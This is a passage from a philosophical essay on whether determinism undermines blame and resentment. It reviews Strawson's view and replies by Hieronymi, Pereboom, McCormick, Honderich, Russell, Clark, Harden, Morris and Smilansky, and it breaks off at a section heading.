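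People can also look at a normal adult in this way for a while, to escape the strain of involvement, to plan a policy or to satisfy their curiosity. Ben might find it restful to spend an evening thinking of Anna as an interesting example of what unreliable parents do to a child. Strawson doubted that anyone could keep this up for long.

He thought that people tend to be more objective about someone whose upbringing was unusually unfortunate. But on his account the damage matters, not the mere fact that the person's character has causes. If Anna's parents had left her incapable of ordinary friendship, Ben would have a reason to stop expecting things from her. But they left her only somewhat unreliable, which is a fault friends complain about.

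### Whether determinism excuses or exempts everyone

The lecture's central argument is that determinism would neither excuse everyone nor exempt everyone. It would excuse everyone only if it implied that nobody ever hurts anybody out of malice or indifference. It doesn't imply this, since Anna remembered her promise and preferred the lake, whatever caused her preference. As Strawson puts it, a world in which everyone always had an excuse would be one of universal goodwill, which determinism does not imply.

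He also denied that determinism could exempt everyone, because people exempt others for being abnormal and not everybody can be abnormal. He added that when people exempt someone, it isn't because they think that person's behaviour is determined and their own isn't. Parents hold a child more responsible as she grows up, but he thought it would be grotesque to suppose that her behaviour is gradually ceasing to be determined. Similarly, when a psychoanalyst helps a patient to act on conscious purposes instead of unconscious ones, the patient's actions still have causes.

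The point about children is a good one, but critics have objected to both parts of the main argument. John Martin Fischer points out that Strawson's list of excuses includes "He couldn't help it". If determinism means that nobody can ever help what they do, perhaps everyone has that excuse. A follower of Strawson can answer that Ben accepts this plea only when it shows that no one meant him any harm. "I couldn't help it, I was pushed" shows this, but "I couldn't help it, I have always put myself first" does not.

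Paul Russell's objection concerns exemptions from responsibility. *Practical Compatibilism and Ultimacy Pessimism*, a chapter of *Justifying Blame*, describes his example of a genetic mutation that leaves every human being morally undeveloped and mentally incapacitated. That condition would be normal, but by present standards nobody would be responsible for anything. Everybody could be incapacitated even though not everybody can be abnormal, and skeptics think that determinism incapacitates everybody in the way that matters for responsibility.

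Hieronymi gives the fullest defence of Strawson on this point. She asks us to imagine a society in which everyone naturally has the self-control, attention and memory of someone who is fairly drunk. Its members would not regard an outburst or a forgotten request as disrespectful, because they would have come to expect of one another only what most of them could manage. They would therefore not be overlooking any disrespect, even though they would seem to a visitor to put up with constant rudeness. She concludes that people exempt from blame only those who fall well outside the ordinary range, and that no fact about all human beings could be a reason to exempt them all. If determinism is true, it has always been true, and people's expectations of one another already allow for whatever it makes impossible.

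Hieronymi acknowledges that this defence has an awkward consequence. If expectations adjust to what is common, a kind of contempt would seem to stop being disrespectful once enough people were incapable of anything better. She answers that people also have ideals, such as equality, and can use them to criticise the standards that everyone around them accepts. They do not have to prove that an ideal is correct before using it this way, as long as it is the kind of thing that could be correct.

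The answer deals with relativism, but fairness is an ideal too, and a skeptic can claim that it is unfair to make people suffer for failures that were ultimately their bad luck. In *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, a critical notice of Hieronymi's earlier book on Strawson, Heyndels makes the related suggestion that the wish to go beyond our present standards of responsibility is itself part of moral practice, and that those who think determinism threatens responsibility are expressing that wish.

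Rajendra Prasad found a simpler gap in the argument. Strawson had shown at most that determinism does not imply that any of the usual excuses or exemptions apply. Determinism might still be a separate reason to stop resenting people. Strawson could rule this out by assuming that there are no other reasons, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, draws attention to Strawson's little-known reply. In 1995 Strawson agreed with Prasad that the argument was either invalid or question-begging, but he then defended compatibilism directly. He granted that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. He took this to mean that no overwhelming compulsion forced the person to act, that she had the strength, intelligence, money and opportunity to do something else, and that ideally she knew what she was doing and chose it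 in the light of her own beliefs and preferences. None of this requires an uncaused choice. He had written a few years earlier that nobody withdraws a moral criticism on hearing that it wasn't in the man's nature to help, and that if anything they make it more firmly.

Anna easily meets these conditions. But Professor Plum does too when the neuroscientists have programmed him from birth to be selfish, and many people still hesitate to blame him. Hieronymi's point about the ordinary range doesn't explain their hesitation either, since Plum can reason, recognise moral considerations and have ordinary relationships. Compatibilists who follow Strawson therefore can't avoid the dispute about manipulation. They have to say that Plum is to blame or explain why being programmed by scientists affects blame when being shaped by parents doesn't.

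### Whether people could stop resenting each other

In 1962 Strawson gave another reason to think that determinism was beside the point. He found it "practically inconceivable" that a theory could lead people to take the objective attitude towards everyone, all the time. Love between adults, friendship and quarrels all involve being open to gratitude and resentment, and people without them would be terribly isolated. He compared this commitment to the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which nobody chose or could give up. One can criticise a hasty conclusion about tomorrow's weather, but it is a mistake to ask what justifies the whole habit. In the same way, Ben may ask whether his anger at Anna is justified, but according to Strawson it makes no sense to ask whether people are justified in responding to ill will at all.

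Strawson is probably right that people can't stop feeling resentment, but Gary Watson asks, "So what if it's true?" A skeptic can accept this and still think that resentment is unjustified. *Revisiting Strawsonian Arguments from Inescapability* (Szigeti 2012) makes this point using Strawson's own account of excuses. Suppose Ben hears that a truck hit Anna's car on her way to his house, and he still can't stop being angry at her. His anger is unavoidable, but by Strawson's standards it is unjustified, because Anna has an excuse. If one instance of anger can be both unavoidable and unjustified, it is hard to see why the whole practice could not be. R. Jay Wallace, a compatibilist, also accepts that resentment may be inevitable and still fail to meet our own standards of fairness.

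Russell adds that Strawson's claim concerns only the general tendency. Nobody can stop being prone to fear, but many people have talked themselves out of being afraid of a particular spider. Similarly, Ben may be unable to stop being prone to resentment but able to let go of his resentment of Anna. If determinism is a reason to let go in her case, it is equally a reason in every other case, and he can act on it one case at a time. Skeptics who forgive themselves for a flash of anger but try not to hold a grudge take roughly this approach.

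Strawson anticipated the objection and replied that anyone who still asks whether the whole practice is rational has "utterly failed to grasp" how deep the commitment goes. Hieronymi defends him by arguing that living together through such reactions is a natural fact about human beings, like using language, and that natural facts of this sort are neither justified nor unjustified. Heyndels thinks that she has understood Strawson correctly but that her defence will not persuade his opponents. To persuade them, he says, she would need many more examples where it plainly makes no sense to ask for a justification.

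Strawson's comparison of resentment with expectations about the future is too weak for his argument. It is very hard to argue against relying on past experience without relying on it. But a person can criticise resentment without feeling any, and can appeal to a principle that resentful people already accept, that it is wrong to be angry with someone who has an excuse. Szigeti also notes that the skeptics' challenge does not sound confused, even to people who reject it. The objection seems to succeed, and resentment is not justified just because people cannot escape it.

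### Whether it would be better to keep resentment

Strawson also considered what would be rational if people did have a choice. He thought they should weigh the gains and losses to human life, and that whether determinism is true would have no bearing on the result. He clearly expected the losses to be larger. Susan Wolf, who sympathises with him, went as far as to say that people who lived as if nobody were free and responsible would have to give up all their values.

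Szigeti calls this an exaggeration. Setting fire to a cat would still be horrendous, and people could still admire Mozart's music even if his genes had determined every note. He accepts the more modest claim that responsibility makes certain valuable things possible. One is indignation on behalf of a complete stranger, and its absence would be a loss. But this loss might be worth accepting in return for less guilt or more enlightened ways of dealing with offenders. Some people may also want to live in accordance with the facts, whatever the consequences for them.

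The facts also affect the sum because, if nobody deserves the pain that resentment causes, all of that pain counts as a loss from keeping resentment. Compatibilists and skeptics disagree about whether determinism would mean that nobody deserves that pain, so Strawson was not entitled to say that determinism makes no difference to the choice. As Szigeti points out, Strawson let other facts about the causes of an action, such as ignorance and coercion, count as reasons not to blame someone. It would therefore not help him to say that a theory about the universe can't be a practical reason for anything.

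What we would lose by giving up resentment also depends on what would replace it. Strawson compared ordinary life with a world in which everyone treats everyone else as a patient. Skeptics such as Pereboom propose something much milder, in which people still argue, love one another and feel hurt. Fischer rejects this version of skepticism but grants, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, that it is "not as bad as it sounds". So defenders of resentment have to show what it adds to hurt feelings and honest argument.

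Weighing gains and losses also cannot support every kind of blame. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as consequentialist, meaning that the practice is justified by the good it does. If that is right, the defence could show that people ought to go on resenting each other, but not that Anna deserves resentment in the basic sense, because basic desert by definition does not depend on such benefits.

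### The entrenched chauvinist

Hieronymi defends resentment without appealing to its benefits. Pereboom holds that people who are angry with a wrongdoer assume he could have avoided acting as he did. Hieronymi says she does not assume this, and she describes a chauvinist whose self-esteem would not survive competing with women on equal terms. He complains that his institution will have to lower its standards if it promotes women at the same rate as men. In fact it would only be holding women to the standards it already uses for men, but to him this feels like lowering them. He could not see things differently without a psychological overhaul that he can neither imagine nor bring about. He probably became this way before he could have avoided it.

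Hieronymi resents the man who can't stop despising women, because what he thinks and does is disrespectful and damages women's careers and lives, even if he can't think otherwise. She compares resentment with distrust. We have no reason to trust an unreliable man just because he can't make himself more reliable, and the same reasoning applies to finding a man's contempt for women unobjectionable because he can't stop feeling it. The standards of respect exist to protect people who would suffer without them, and they still apply to someone who is unable to meet them.

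Hieronymi's view goes further than Strawson's did in 1995. Strawson allowed that the chauvinist might not be responsible if he lacks the mental resources to think differently, but Hieronymi does not excuse him even then. If she is right, becoming convinced that Anna could not have chosen otherwise would give Ben no reason to stop resenting her, because he would still know that she had disregarded him.

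Hieronymi also denies that her resentment is meant to achieve anything. It may have useful effects, such as discouraging contempt, but these are not her reasons for feeling it. She compares it to a parent's pride in their teenagers, which may build up the teenagers' self-esteem, though the parent can't feel proud for that purpose. Similarly, if she decided that protesting against the chauvinist would do more harm than good, she would keep quiet but resent him as much as before. She is not trying to punish or improve him, since she is another adult, not his mother or teacher. In resenting him, she is responding to a threat that his way of seeing the world poses to her and to women like her.

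The example is convincing against the claim that anger always assumes an ability to do better, since many people are angry with bigots whom they consider hopeless. It is less effective against Pereboom's main argument, which concerns the source of an action rather than the ability to avoid it. The comparison with distrust is imperfect. If Ben distrusts Anna, he makes a prediction about her and stops asking her for lifts, and he can do this without wishing her any less well. According to Strawson, a person who resents someone partly withdraws goodwill from them and becomes readier to accept their suffering. Anna's disregard is enough to make it true that she disregarded Ben, but a further argument is needed to show that he may wish her a little less well because of it.

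### McCormick's defence of blame

In *The Problem of Blame* (2022), McCormick tries to supply such an argument. She defends what she calls reactive blame, the angry kind that hurts. She argues mainly against Pereboom, Caruso and Waller, and she calls philosophers who want to get rid of reactive blame "curmudgeons", a word she borrows from Christopher Franklin. She says that blame, like punishment, causes harm, so justifying either requires showing that it is valuable and that the wrongdoer deserves it.

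McCormick's account of the value of blame begins with victims. People who treat someone badly act as if that person did not matter much. By getting angry on the victim's behalf, others show that the victim does matter, and they defend her against such treatment. McCormick argues that angry blame does this better than any calmer response. If Ben's friends heard what Anna did and said only that it was a pity and that her childhood had been difficult, he might well doubt that they were on his side.

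She proposes that people deserve blame in the basic sense when it is a fitting response to what they did, roughly as fear is a fitting response to danger. She gives two reasons to think it sometimes is. First, everybody trusts some of their moral judgments, and resentment resembles those judgments in the ways that bear on whether to trust them, so it would be arbitrary to believe the judgments and dismiss the resentment. Second, emotions resemble perceptions. If something looks red, that is some evidence that it is red, and if an act strikes people as an outrage, that is indirect evidence that there are moral reasons to resent it.

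These arguments give resentment some weight as evidence, but perhaps not very much. People can check whether something is red by changing the light or asking someone else to look, but it is much less clear how to check whether a person they resent deserves blame. Waller's account of the urge to strike back is also a reason to distrust resentment. And if moral appearances count as evidence, so does the feeling that Plum is blameless when scientists press a button, which supports the skeptics.

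A fitting response can also be wrong, as when someone laughs at a good joke during a funeral. Resentment might likewise fit what Anna did even if it is wrong to make her suffer from it. McCormick can reply that this is why she argues separately for the value of blame. She then has to show that this value is large enough to justify the hurt, and that milder responses would not protect victims nearly as well.

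In the second part of her book, McCormick addresses readers who still doubt that anyone deserves blame, and she argues that skeptics have two tasks. First, they must show that the belief that people deserve blame is mistaken, rather than some other belief that conflicts with it. A compatibilist, for example, would say the mistake is thinking that people deserve blame only if they are the ultimate source of what they do. Second, skeptics must explain why people should abandon free will and blame instead of revising their ideas about them. When people learned that whales were not fish, they revised their idea of whales instead of concluding that there were none. McCormick thinks the skeptics' prospects are grim, because she believes that what "free will" refers to depends partly on people's practical interests, which favour keeping the idea.

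The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but Pereboom meets some of it. He revises a good deal, keeping answerability and a kind of blame built on it, and giving up only basic desert and the feelings he thinks depend on it. His proposal therefore looks more like the correction about whales than McCormick's description suggests.

McCormick ends with the dark side of blame. She accepts that belief in free will appears to go with some deeply troubling political beliefs, and that blame may hurt people who do not deserve it. But she denies that these problems are a sufficient reason to eliminate blame. In her view, skeptics have paid too little attention to victims' testimony, and anyone who put that testimony first would have a strong reason, based on empathy, to keep blame. She is surely right that a theory of blame should not be mainly about the comfort of wrongdoers. Victims' testimony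 can show how much blame matters to them, but not, by itself, that the people who hurt them deserve it. Some victims might be satisfied with moral protest, as long as it was plainly on their side.

### How the skeptics reply

Skeptics can accept nearly everything Strawson said about the quality of people's wills. Pereboom agrees that Anna disregarded Ben and that Ben has good reason to mind. But he holds that resentment also involves a belief in desert, and Strawson's remark about withdrawing goodwill gives this some support. If resentment makes Ben readier to see Anna suffer, whether it is justified depends on what she deserves as well as on how she regarded him.

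Resentment as Hieronymi describes it does not seem to be of this kind, and she does not defend the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Pereboom allows in principle that there can be moral anger without any thought of payback. Because of the harm he sees in anger, he advises people to train themselves out of that too, and he thinks that individuals and whole cultures can do so. Hieronymi replies that if anger does harm because its targets become defensive, then perhaps they should learn to be less fragile. She also wonders whether clumsy accusations do more damage than anger does, in which case a calm but condescending critic might be no improvement. Both points are fair, but Ben has much more influence over his own temper than over how Anna takes criticism.

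The skeptics also reply that we need not give up every reactive attitude. Strawson argued that we can't give up resentment, indignation or guilt without giving up the other two, but on Pereboom's proposal Ben could give up all three and still demand consideration from Anna and care whether he got it.

Strawson's view leaves more room for this than his warnings suggest. He wrote that there is endless room for criticism and modification inside the general framework of human attitudes, and he admitted that his descriptions of those attitudes probably reflected his own culture. Hieronymi, defending him, says that a society must have some way of responding to disregard but need not have ours. It might respond with a special form of disappointment where we feel resentment, which is close to what Pereboom recommends. If such a society is possible, then Strawson's argument supports Ben's right to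 expect consideration from Anna and to mind when he doesn't get it, but not resentment in particular. Hieronymi would still tell Ben that nothing is wrong with his anger as long as it is accurate, while Pereboom would tell him that disappointment can be just as accurate and is less likely to make him lose a friend.

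## The view that blame should soften but not disappear

Ted Honderich thought that people like Ben are drawn to both answers because they have two ways of thinking about blame. He believed that determinism undermines one but not the other, and that blame should therefore shrink but not disappear. Tom Clark and the geneticist Kathryn Paige Harden have also looked for a middle position. Anyone who takes such a position has to explain why causes that reduce Anna's blame don't remove it altogether.

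### Two families of attitudes

Honderich began with people's hopes for things like a successful career or a decent family life, which they expect to achieve through their own actions. Some of these "life-hopes" include an idea of origination, in which a person thinks that his future is not yet settled and that he can rise above his nature and circumstances. Other hopes require only voluntariness, which means acting from desires one embraces, without being in conflict with oneself or at the mercy of other people. Near-determinism rules out the first kind of hope but not the second.

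Honderich found the same division in people's feelings about each other. In a summary reprinted in Doyle's *Honderich and Free Will* (2013), he argues that gratitude and resentment both assume that the other person could have acted differently. People can understand this assumption in two ways. It may mean only that the person knew what she was doing, acted in character and was not compelled, all of which is true of Anna. Or it may mean that she also had the power of origination, which near-determinism rules out.

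Moral disapproval divides in the same way. Honderich's example is a husband and father who behaves viciously because he expects a divorce. People who hear about him want him to suffer at least some discomfort, and Honderich thought that by reflecting on this desire they could see that it depends on origination. But they can also disapprove of him with the purpose of morality in mind, which requires only that he acted voluntarily.

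Someone who comes to believe in determinism and dwells on the first family of attitudes will feel dismay, as if morality had collapsed. Honderich wrote that determinism had "certainly got me down in the past". Someone who dwells on the second family will insist that nothing has changed, a response Honderich called intransigence. He thought that incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out responsibility, overlook the attitudes that survive it, while compatibilists overlook the ones that don't. In his view, both sides wrongly assume that people have a single idea of freedom. Intransigence is partly a bluff, because a person has to ignore half of what he feels to keep it up, as he also does to sustain dismay.

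Honderich's alternative, affirmation, is to accept that some of one's desires are hopeless and try to take more satisfaction in the rest. He thought the conflict was between desires, so logic and the analysis of words could not settle it. It helps to ask how much what one is giving up was worth and to look for compensations. For example, someone who stops believing that he originated his successes also escapes some of the pain of believing that he originated his failures.

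Affirmation would change Ben's resentment without ending it. He would stop resenting Anna for failing to use a power she never had, and he would try to stop wanting her to suffer. He would still mind that she remembered the appointment, was free to come and preferred the lake. His gratitude to the neighbour who drives him to the next appointment would shrink in the same way. Honderich thought people would find it easier to give up part of their gratitude if they could also get rid of some resentment.

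This view assumes that people can tell which parts of their feelings depend on origination. Ben probably doesn't feel two separate kinds of anger, and Honderich's evidence that some of his anger depends on origination is mainly what people notice when they reflect. Hieronymi could reflect on her resentment of the entrenched chauvinist and find no thought of origination in it. If she is right about herself, she has nothing to give up, so affirmation may be good advice for some people and unnecessary for others. Honderich, however, held that everyone has both families of attitudes.

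### Whether Honderich was a skeptic

Caruso argues that Honderich was a free will skeptic all along. Honderich held that near-determinism is true, that it rules out origination, and that only origination could make people deserve blame in the basic sense. It follows that nobody deserves blame in that sense, which is the skeptics' central claim. Caruso complains that Honderich's talk of two conceptions of freedom makes him sound like a compatibilist about one of them. Most compatibilists think that voluntariness, suitably defined, is enough for basic desert, but Honderich did not.

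Honderich's own words give Caruso some support. In the summary that Doyle reprints, Honderich denied that origination is more fundamental than voluntariness. But in 2013 he called origination "the primary ordinary sense, the sense that matters", which is hard to reconcile with giving the two ideas equal standing.

Russell reads Honderich differently from Caruso. He thinks affirmation involves rejecting general skepticism about responsibility, because voluntariness provides a basis for credible forms of responsibility. Russell and Caruso can both be right, since they have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Honderich denied that Anna deserves to suffer, but he also thought her moral standing depends on what she voluntarily does. Pereboom takes a very similar view with his idea of answerability.

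The remaining disagreement is mostly about how people should feel. Caruso hoped to persuade Honderich to share his optimism about life without basic desert, but Honderich thought people would lose something they had reason to want. Honderich's attitude may be easier for victims to accept. A man whose daughter has been murdered might agree, after a long struggle, that the killer does not deserve to suffer, and still be offended to be told that he is better off for thinking so.

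### Blame in spite of luck

Russell agrees with most of what distinguishes affirmation from its rivals, but he thinks Honderich missed a deeper source of unease. Nearly everyone in the debate assumes what Russell calls the exclusion premise, that a person is free and responsible for an action only if fate and luck did not settle it. Skeptics conclude that nobody is responsible, because they think luck settles everything. Compatibilists try to show that luck does not settle the actions of people who can reason and control themselves.

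Compatibilists often point out that determinism is not fatalism, since what people do still makes a difference. Russell accepts this but finds the reply shallow, because the worry is about the world's effects on Anna, not her effects on it. Those effects include the abilities she reasons with and the occasions on which she needs them.

Russell proposes giving up the exclusion premise. On his view, Anna is free and responsible, and it is also partly her bad luck that she is the kind of person who went to the lake. He calls this free will pessimism because it offers no comfort. He treats the situation as a "troubling predicament to be acknowledged", not as a puzzle with a solution. Honderich traced all the dismay to the loss of origination, which suggests that the surviving part of responsibility is untroubled. Russell thinks this part is troubling too. He compares affirmation to the well-known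 drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Honderich rightly wanted people to see both animals, but on the most natural reading of his theory, he kept the exclusion premise in both ways of seeing.

The criticism is fair, and it shows how someone could hold Anna responsible without denying that luck played a part. But the exclusion premise is popular because it seems unjust to hold people responsible for what they don't control. Russell attributes its popularity to the wish for a kind of responsibility that doesn't depend on luck and for a consoling picture of moral life. Both explanations may be correct even if the premise is true. If Russell is right to reject it, luck no longer gives Ben a reason to blame Anna less, though it does give him a reason to feel uneasy about blaming her, and perhaps to remember that his own better record was partly due to good luck.

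### Clark's mitigation response

Tom Clark is more interested in how understanding affects anger. In *The Mitigation Response*, a post on his newsletter twc3, he starts with the worst offenders. He thinks people picture someone like Hitler as a self-created monster because they believe that at some point he could have chosen to become a different man. This picture seems to justify unlimited anger and the worst punishment available. But it fails when we ask why he didn't act differently if he could have done so in exactly the same circumstances, because any answer has to describe the causes of what he did.

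Clark argues that once people see this, they spread causal responsibility over everything that formed the offender, including his biology, parents, teachers, heroes and political surroundings. Their anger cools, because it depended on believing that he alone was responsible for what he had become. Clark calls this cooling the mitigation response. He also expects it to make people more practical, since they might change any of those influences to prevent the next crime.

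The offender is still the nearest and most obvious cause of the harm, and ignoring him would leave one of its causes unaddressed. Clark therefore wants to hold offenders accountable and contain those who are dangerous. He warns against confusing explanations with excuses, and he denies that understanding an offender obliges anyone to forgive him. He applies the same reasoning to ordinary failings, including one's own. Ben could still ask Anna for an apology but be less inclined to spend a month composing cruel messages to her.

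Spreading causal responsibility to Anna's parents adds to the list of things worth changing, but it does not by itself reduce what any of them has to answer for. Clark could be read as treating blame as a fixed quantity, so that whatever goes to her parents comes off her share. But if two men push a stranger's car into a river, neither can plead that he is only half to blame because the other helped. Similarly, if Anna's father had talked her into going to the lake, Ben might be angry with both of them and no less angry with her.

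Clark's argument works better as the correction of a mistake. People who believe that a wrongdoer made himself evil from nothing are angrier than the facts warrant, and explaining what shaped him removes the excess anger. How much anger this would reduce depends on how common the belief is. If Ben never supposed that Anna created her own temperament, he has less to correct. Experiments are needed to test whether learning about a wrongdoer's past reduces people's anger.

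Clark rejects any retribution that rests on libertarian free will. His middle course is therefore about anger and accountability, not a reduced amount of basic desert.

### Harden on inherited dispositions

Kathryn Paige Harden, a behavioural geneticist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses blame in her book *Original Sin* (2026). She grew up as an evangelical Christian and later left the church. According to The Spectator Australia, she and a collaborator combined data on the DNA of 1.5 million people and gave each person a genetic score covering behaviour such as drinking and smoking. Fewer than 20 percent of low scorers had ever been arrested, compared with 40 percent of high scorers.

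In these figures, inherited differences are associated with trouble with the law, but most high scorers had never been arrested. Genes also work partly through other people. *How Genetics Shapes Our Ideas About Vice and Blame* (2026), Undark's review of the book, gives the example of a child with an inherited tendency to aggression whose parents punish her outbursts harshly, which makes her more aggressive. None of this refutes near-determinism, since high scorers who stay out of trouble presumably do so because of other causes that the score leaves out.

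In Nautilus' *The Bad Seed and the Problem of Blame*, Harden says she thinks people interpret such findings through an old religious dispute. Augustine held that human beings inherit a sinful nature and are still guilty. The monk Pelagius and his follower Julian replied that nothing natural could be a sin, because sin requires free will. Harden sees Augustine's view in phrases such as "bad seed" and "natural born killer", and his opponents' view in the assumption that behaviour must be either bad or biological. That assumption has helped people with autism or obesity, because those who accept a biological explanation blame them or their mothers less. It doesn't work well for violence, because people can't easily stop thinking of the harm to the victim as bad.

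Harden thinks a person can inherit a disposition to violence and still be responsible for an attack. The last chapter of her book is a long exchange with a man in prison for kidnapping and assaulting a woman. He had asked Harden what makes a child go bad. She told Nautilus that his inheritance may well have predisposed him to behave badly, but that she does not believe anyone is fundamentally bad. She recommends "not the abolition of punishment, but punishment with forgiveness", with more effort to rehabilitate offenders and less to take revenge on them.

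This position is humane, and it corrects the mistake of thinking that a man's genes can show he is worthless or beyond hope. But someone can believe that the prisoner is not a bad person and still wonder how much blame he deserves for what he did. Harden is reluctant to say, and told Nautilus that she distrusts definitive answers to questions this old. She added that people will go on experiencing themselves as making choices even if the philosophers who deny free will are right. That is true, but we can't tell from the prisoner's experience of choosing whether he deserves his sentence.

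### Morris's objection

Damien Morris (2026) thinks that Harden is avoiding a choice she has to make. (Morris, a researcher at King's College London, is not the Morris who wrote with Caruso about the divine judge.) *Paige Harden's Original Sin and Free Will* starts from the assumption, which Harden shares as an atheist, that all human behaviour has natural causes. Morris says that either moral responsibility is compatible with this or nobody is morally responsible, and he calls this the determinist's dilemma. He argues that by holding people responsible without free will, Harden revives the theology she rejects, since Augustine also told people that they could not help their nature and were still to blame.

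Harden can reply that she offers the prisoner hope, whereas a preacher might have threatened him with hell. This answers the comparison with hellfire, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma because it doesn't explain why he is responsible at all.

Morris had already made a more detailed case against Harden's previous book, *The Genetic Lottery* (2021), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency* (2025). Twin studies divide the differences between people into three parts, associated with genetic differences, the family environment that siblings share, and everything that makes even identical twins differ. For violent crime in Sweden, one study estimated these parts at 55, 13 and 32 percent. Morris reads Harden as treating genes and family environment as luck, for which people deserve neither credit nor blame, and leaving a small portion of the third part for responsibility. He calls this approach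 "free-will-by-subtraction".

Morris points out that the last part is full of luck too. If lightning strikes one twin and damages his brain, the twins will differ, though neither chose it. Charles Darwin wrote that his voyage on the *Beagle*, which shaped his career, had depended on his uncle's offer to drive him thirty miles to Shrewsbury. If people are not responsible for what luck explains, it is "luck all the way down", and subtracting luck leaves nothing for which they are responsible. The percentages also describe differences across a population, so a judge could not use them to work out how much of one man's crime was his own doing.

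This is a decisive objection to free-will-by-subtraction. It is weaker against what Harden told Nautilus about *Original Sin*, because she did not claim there that any part of the prisoner's conduct was uncaused. The dilemma still applies to her, and Morris takes the compatibilist side. In a later part of the article, *The Compatibilist Case for Free Will and Personal Responsibility*, he argues that a cause excuses a wrongdoer only if it leaves him unable to respond to normal incentives, such as the prospect of praise or punishment.

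Morris tests this on the case of Alex, a man with no criminal past who sexually abused his stepdaughter while he had a tumour in the front of his brain. His urges disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. The neuroscientist David Eagleman assumes that the tumour excuses him. Morris replies that brains cause everything people do, so the fact that Alex's brain caused the abuse can't be enough to excuse him. He asks whether Alex still knew that the abuse was wrong, whether he could have sought help beforehand, and whether a greater risk of getting caught would have stopped him. If so, the tumour made Alex a worse man but did not relieve him of responsibility, or at least not of all of it.

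Many readers will hesitate here, for the same reason that they hesitate to blame Professor Plum when scientists have tampered with his brain. A limit in Morris's account also weakens his dilemma. He says that people hold each other responsible to make them behave better, and that praise and blame serve no purpose where they can't change anyone's behaviour. A judge who sentences people after death would have no use for this kind of responsibility, so it does not involve basic desert, and a skeptic could accept it. Harden could therefore agree with the compatibilists that the prisoner is responsible in Morris's sense, and with the skeptics that he does not deserve to suffer. That would answer the dilemma, but she would have to take a more definite position than she likes to.

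### Why causes might reduce blame without removing it

If having causes were enough to reduce the blame for a choice, it would be hard to explain why any blame should remain, since on near-determinism no choice is only half caused. Suppose that Anna's colleague Clare, who has an even temper and had thoroughly reliable parents, leaves a friend stranded in the same way. Clare's choice is as fully caused as Anna's, yet most people would probably be a little gentler with Anna.

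They may only be reacting to the fact that the causes of Anna's choice are easier to see. A happy childhood doesn't prompt the same sympathy, but Clare's choice must have had causes too. Morris attributes a version of this mistake to the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who at one point measured human agency by the behaviour that known causes leave unexplained. Morris calls it incoherent to suppose that causes limit a person's freedom only when somebody knows about them. If Morris is right, Ben should not go easier on Anna just because he has heard about her parents.

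A better reason to soften blame is that doing the right thing may have been harder for Anna. Difficulty comes in degrees. An impulsive woman who learned as a child that promises mean little may need more effort than Clare to turn down a day at the lake. Ben can blame her somewhat less without excusing her, as long as the effort was well within her power. This version of the middle course is stable because it reduces blame only as far as the difficulty justifies. But it is a compatibilist view, and it would be just as reasonable if determinism were false. It also gives no reason to soften blame for Clare, who broke a promise she found easy to keep.

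Honderich and Clark can offer Clare a way to soften blame without subtracting a little for each cause. They give up entirely the part of blame that depends on origination and keep the rest. This position is also stable, because near-determinism undermines that part for everyone and gives no reason to give up the rest. But they agree with the skeptics about basic desert, so their position is in the middle only in how much of ordinary blame they hope to keep.

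Ben could combine the two by no longer wanting either woman to suffer, because he has come to doubt that anyone deserves it, and by expecting slightly less of Anna than of Clare. But he should first check that the promise was harder for Anna to keep. Her parents' habits may explain why she takes promises lightly without having made it any harder for her to pick up the phone that morning.

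## The view that belief in free will should be left alone

Honderich, Clark and Harden all want people to think harder about what makes others act as they do. Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, thinks it is safer if most people don't follow that reasoning to its conclusion. He holds that nobody has libertarian free will, that most people believe they have it, and that so much of morality depends on this false belief that philosophers should not challenge it. He calls this position illusionism.

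Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, describes himself as partly a compatibilist. Many writers assume he is a free will skeptic who keeps some talk of responsibility because it is useful, but he denies this. Like Strawson, he appeals to the way people hold children more responsible as they grow up, since children gain real self-control whether or not determinism is true. But he also thinks the skeptics are partly right, because an adult's choices still come from causes she had no control over. On this view, Anna is responsible for going to the lake, but only in a shallow way, and blaming her involves some injustice.

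Smilansky doubts that people could live well with only shallow responsibility, and he explains why in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble* (2024), a paper directed against the optimistic skeptics. Most people already believe in free will, so he doesn't propose that anyone invent a lie. He would let philosophers go on arguing about it, but he would prefer that even they not take their conclusions fully to heart. He would also try other remedies first, such as making punishment less cruel and giving moderate compatibilism another chance, and rely on illusion only where those fall short.

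### The innocent and the conscientious

Smilansky is especially afraid for innocent people. Societies have often punished people for what their relatives did, and he thinks the idea that punishment should depend on what a person could control may be humanity's greatest achievement. Governments are always tempted to sacrifice individuals for good results, and the belief that nobody may harm the innocent helps to restrain them. But if no one deserves blame, a burglar is, in the deep sense, as innocent as someone who has committed no crime. Smilansky worries more about a moderate, widespread lowering of the standards for prosecution and conviction than about deliberate scapegoating.

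A skeptic can still tell the two men apart, because only one of them broke into a house. Smilansky also grants that if nobody can become guilty, everyone keeps the moral protection that innocent people have now, so in principle skepticism protects more people than the ordinary view does. The danger is that a society that has to lock up some burglars can't fully honour a protection that covers everybody, and may grow careless about it. How likely that is depends on what would replace deserved punishment. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Waller argues that the present system of moral responsibility itself leads to the punishment of innocent people.

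Smilansky thinks conscientious people would lose something too. He describes a mother who brings up her children in poverty through decades of hard choices. If skeptics are right, everything she did resulted from causes beyond her control, and he asks how she could still be proud or her children grateful. They could be glad of her, but people are also glad of a durable car and give it no credit. The comparison makes the skeptics' position look bleaker than it is. Unlike a car, the mother loved her children and gave things up for them, and they can treasure that whatever caused it. As with Ben's gratitude to his neighbour, they would lose only the thought that she deserves credit, but many children would find that a real loss.

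Smilansky's most practical worry is that people will have an excuse for behaving badly. If Anna is already convinced on the morning of the appointment that nobody ever deserves blame, she knows that she can go to the lake and say afterwards, correctly, that she wasn't to blame. Smilansky expects this knowledge to make the lake harder to resist. He argues that we can't sensibly tell people that it is crucial to behave well and then add that they will have an excuse if they don't. Pereboom would answer that Ben could still protest, ask her to change and stop relying on her. We would need experiments to find out whether that would be enough to keep people behaving well.

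### Whether to tell people the truth

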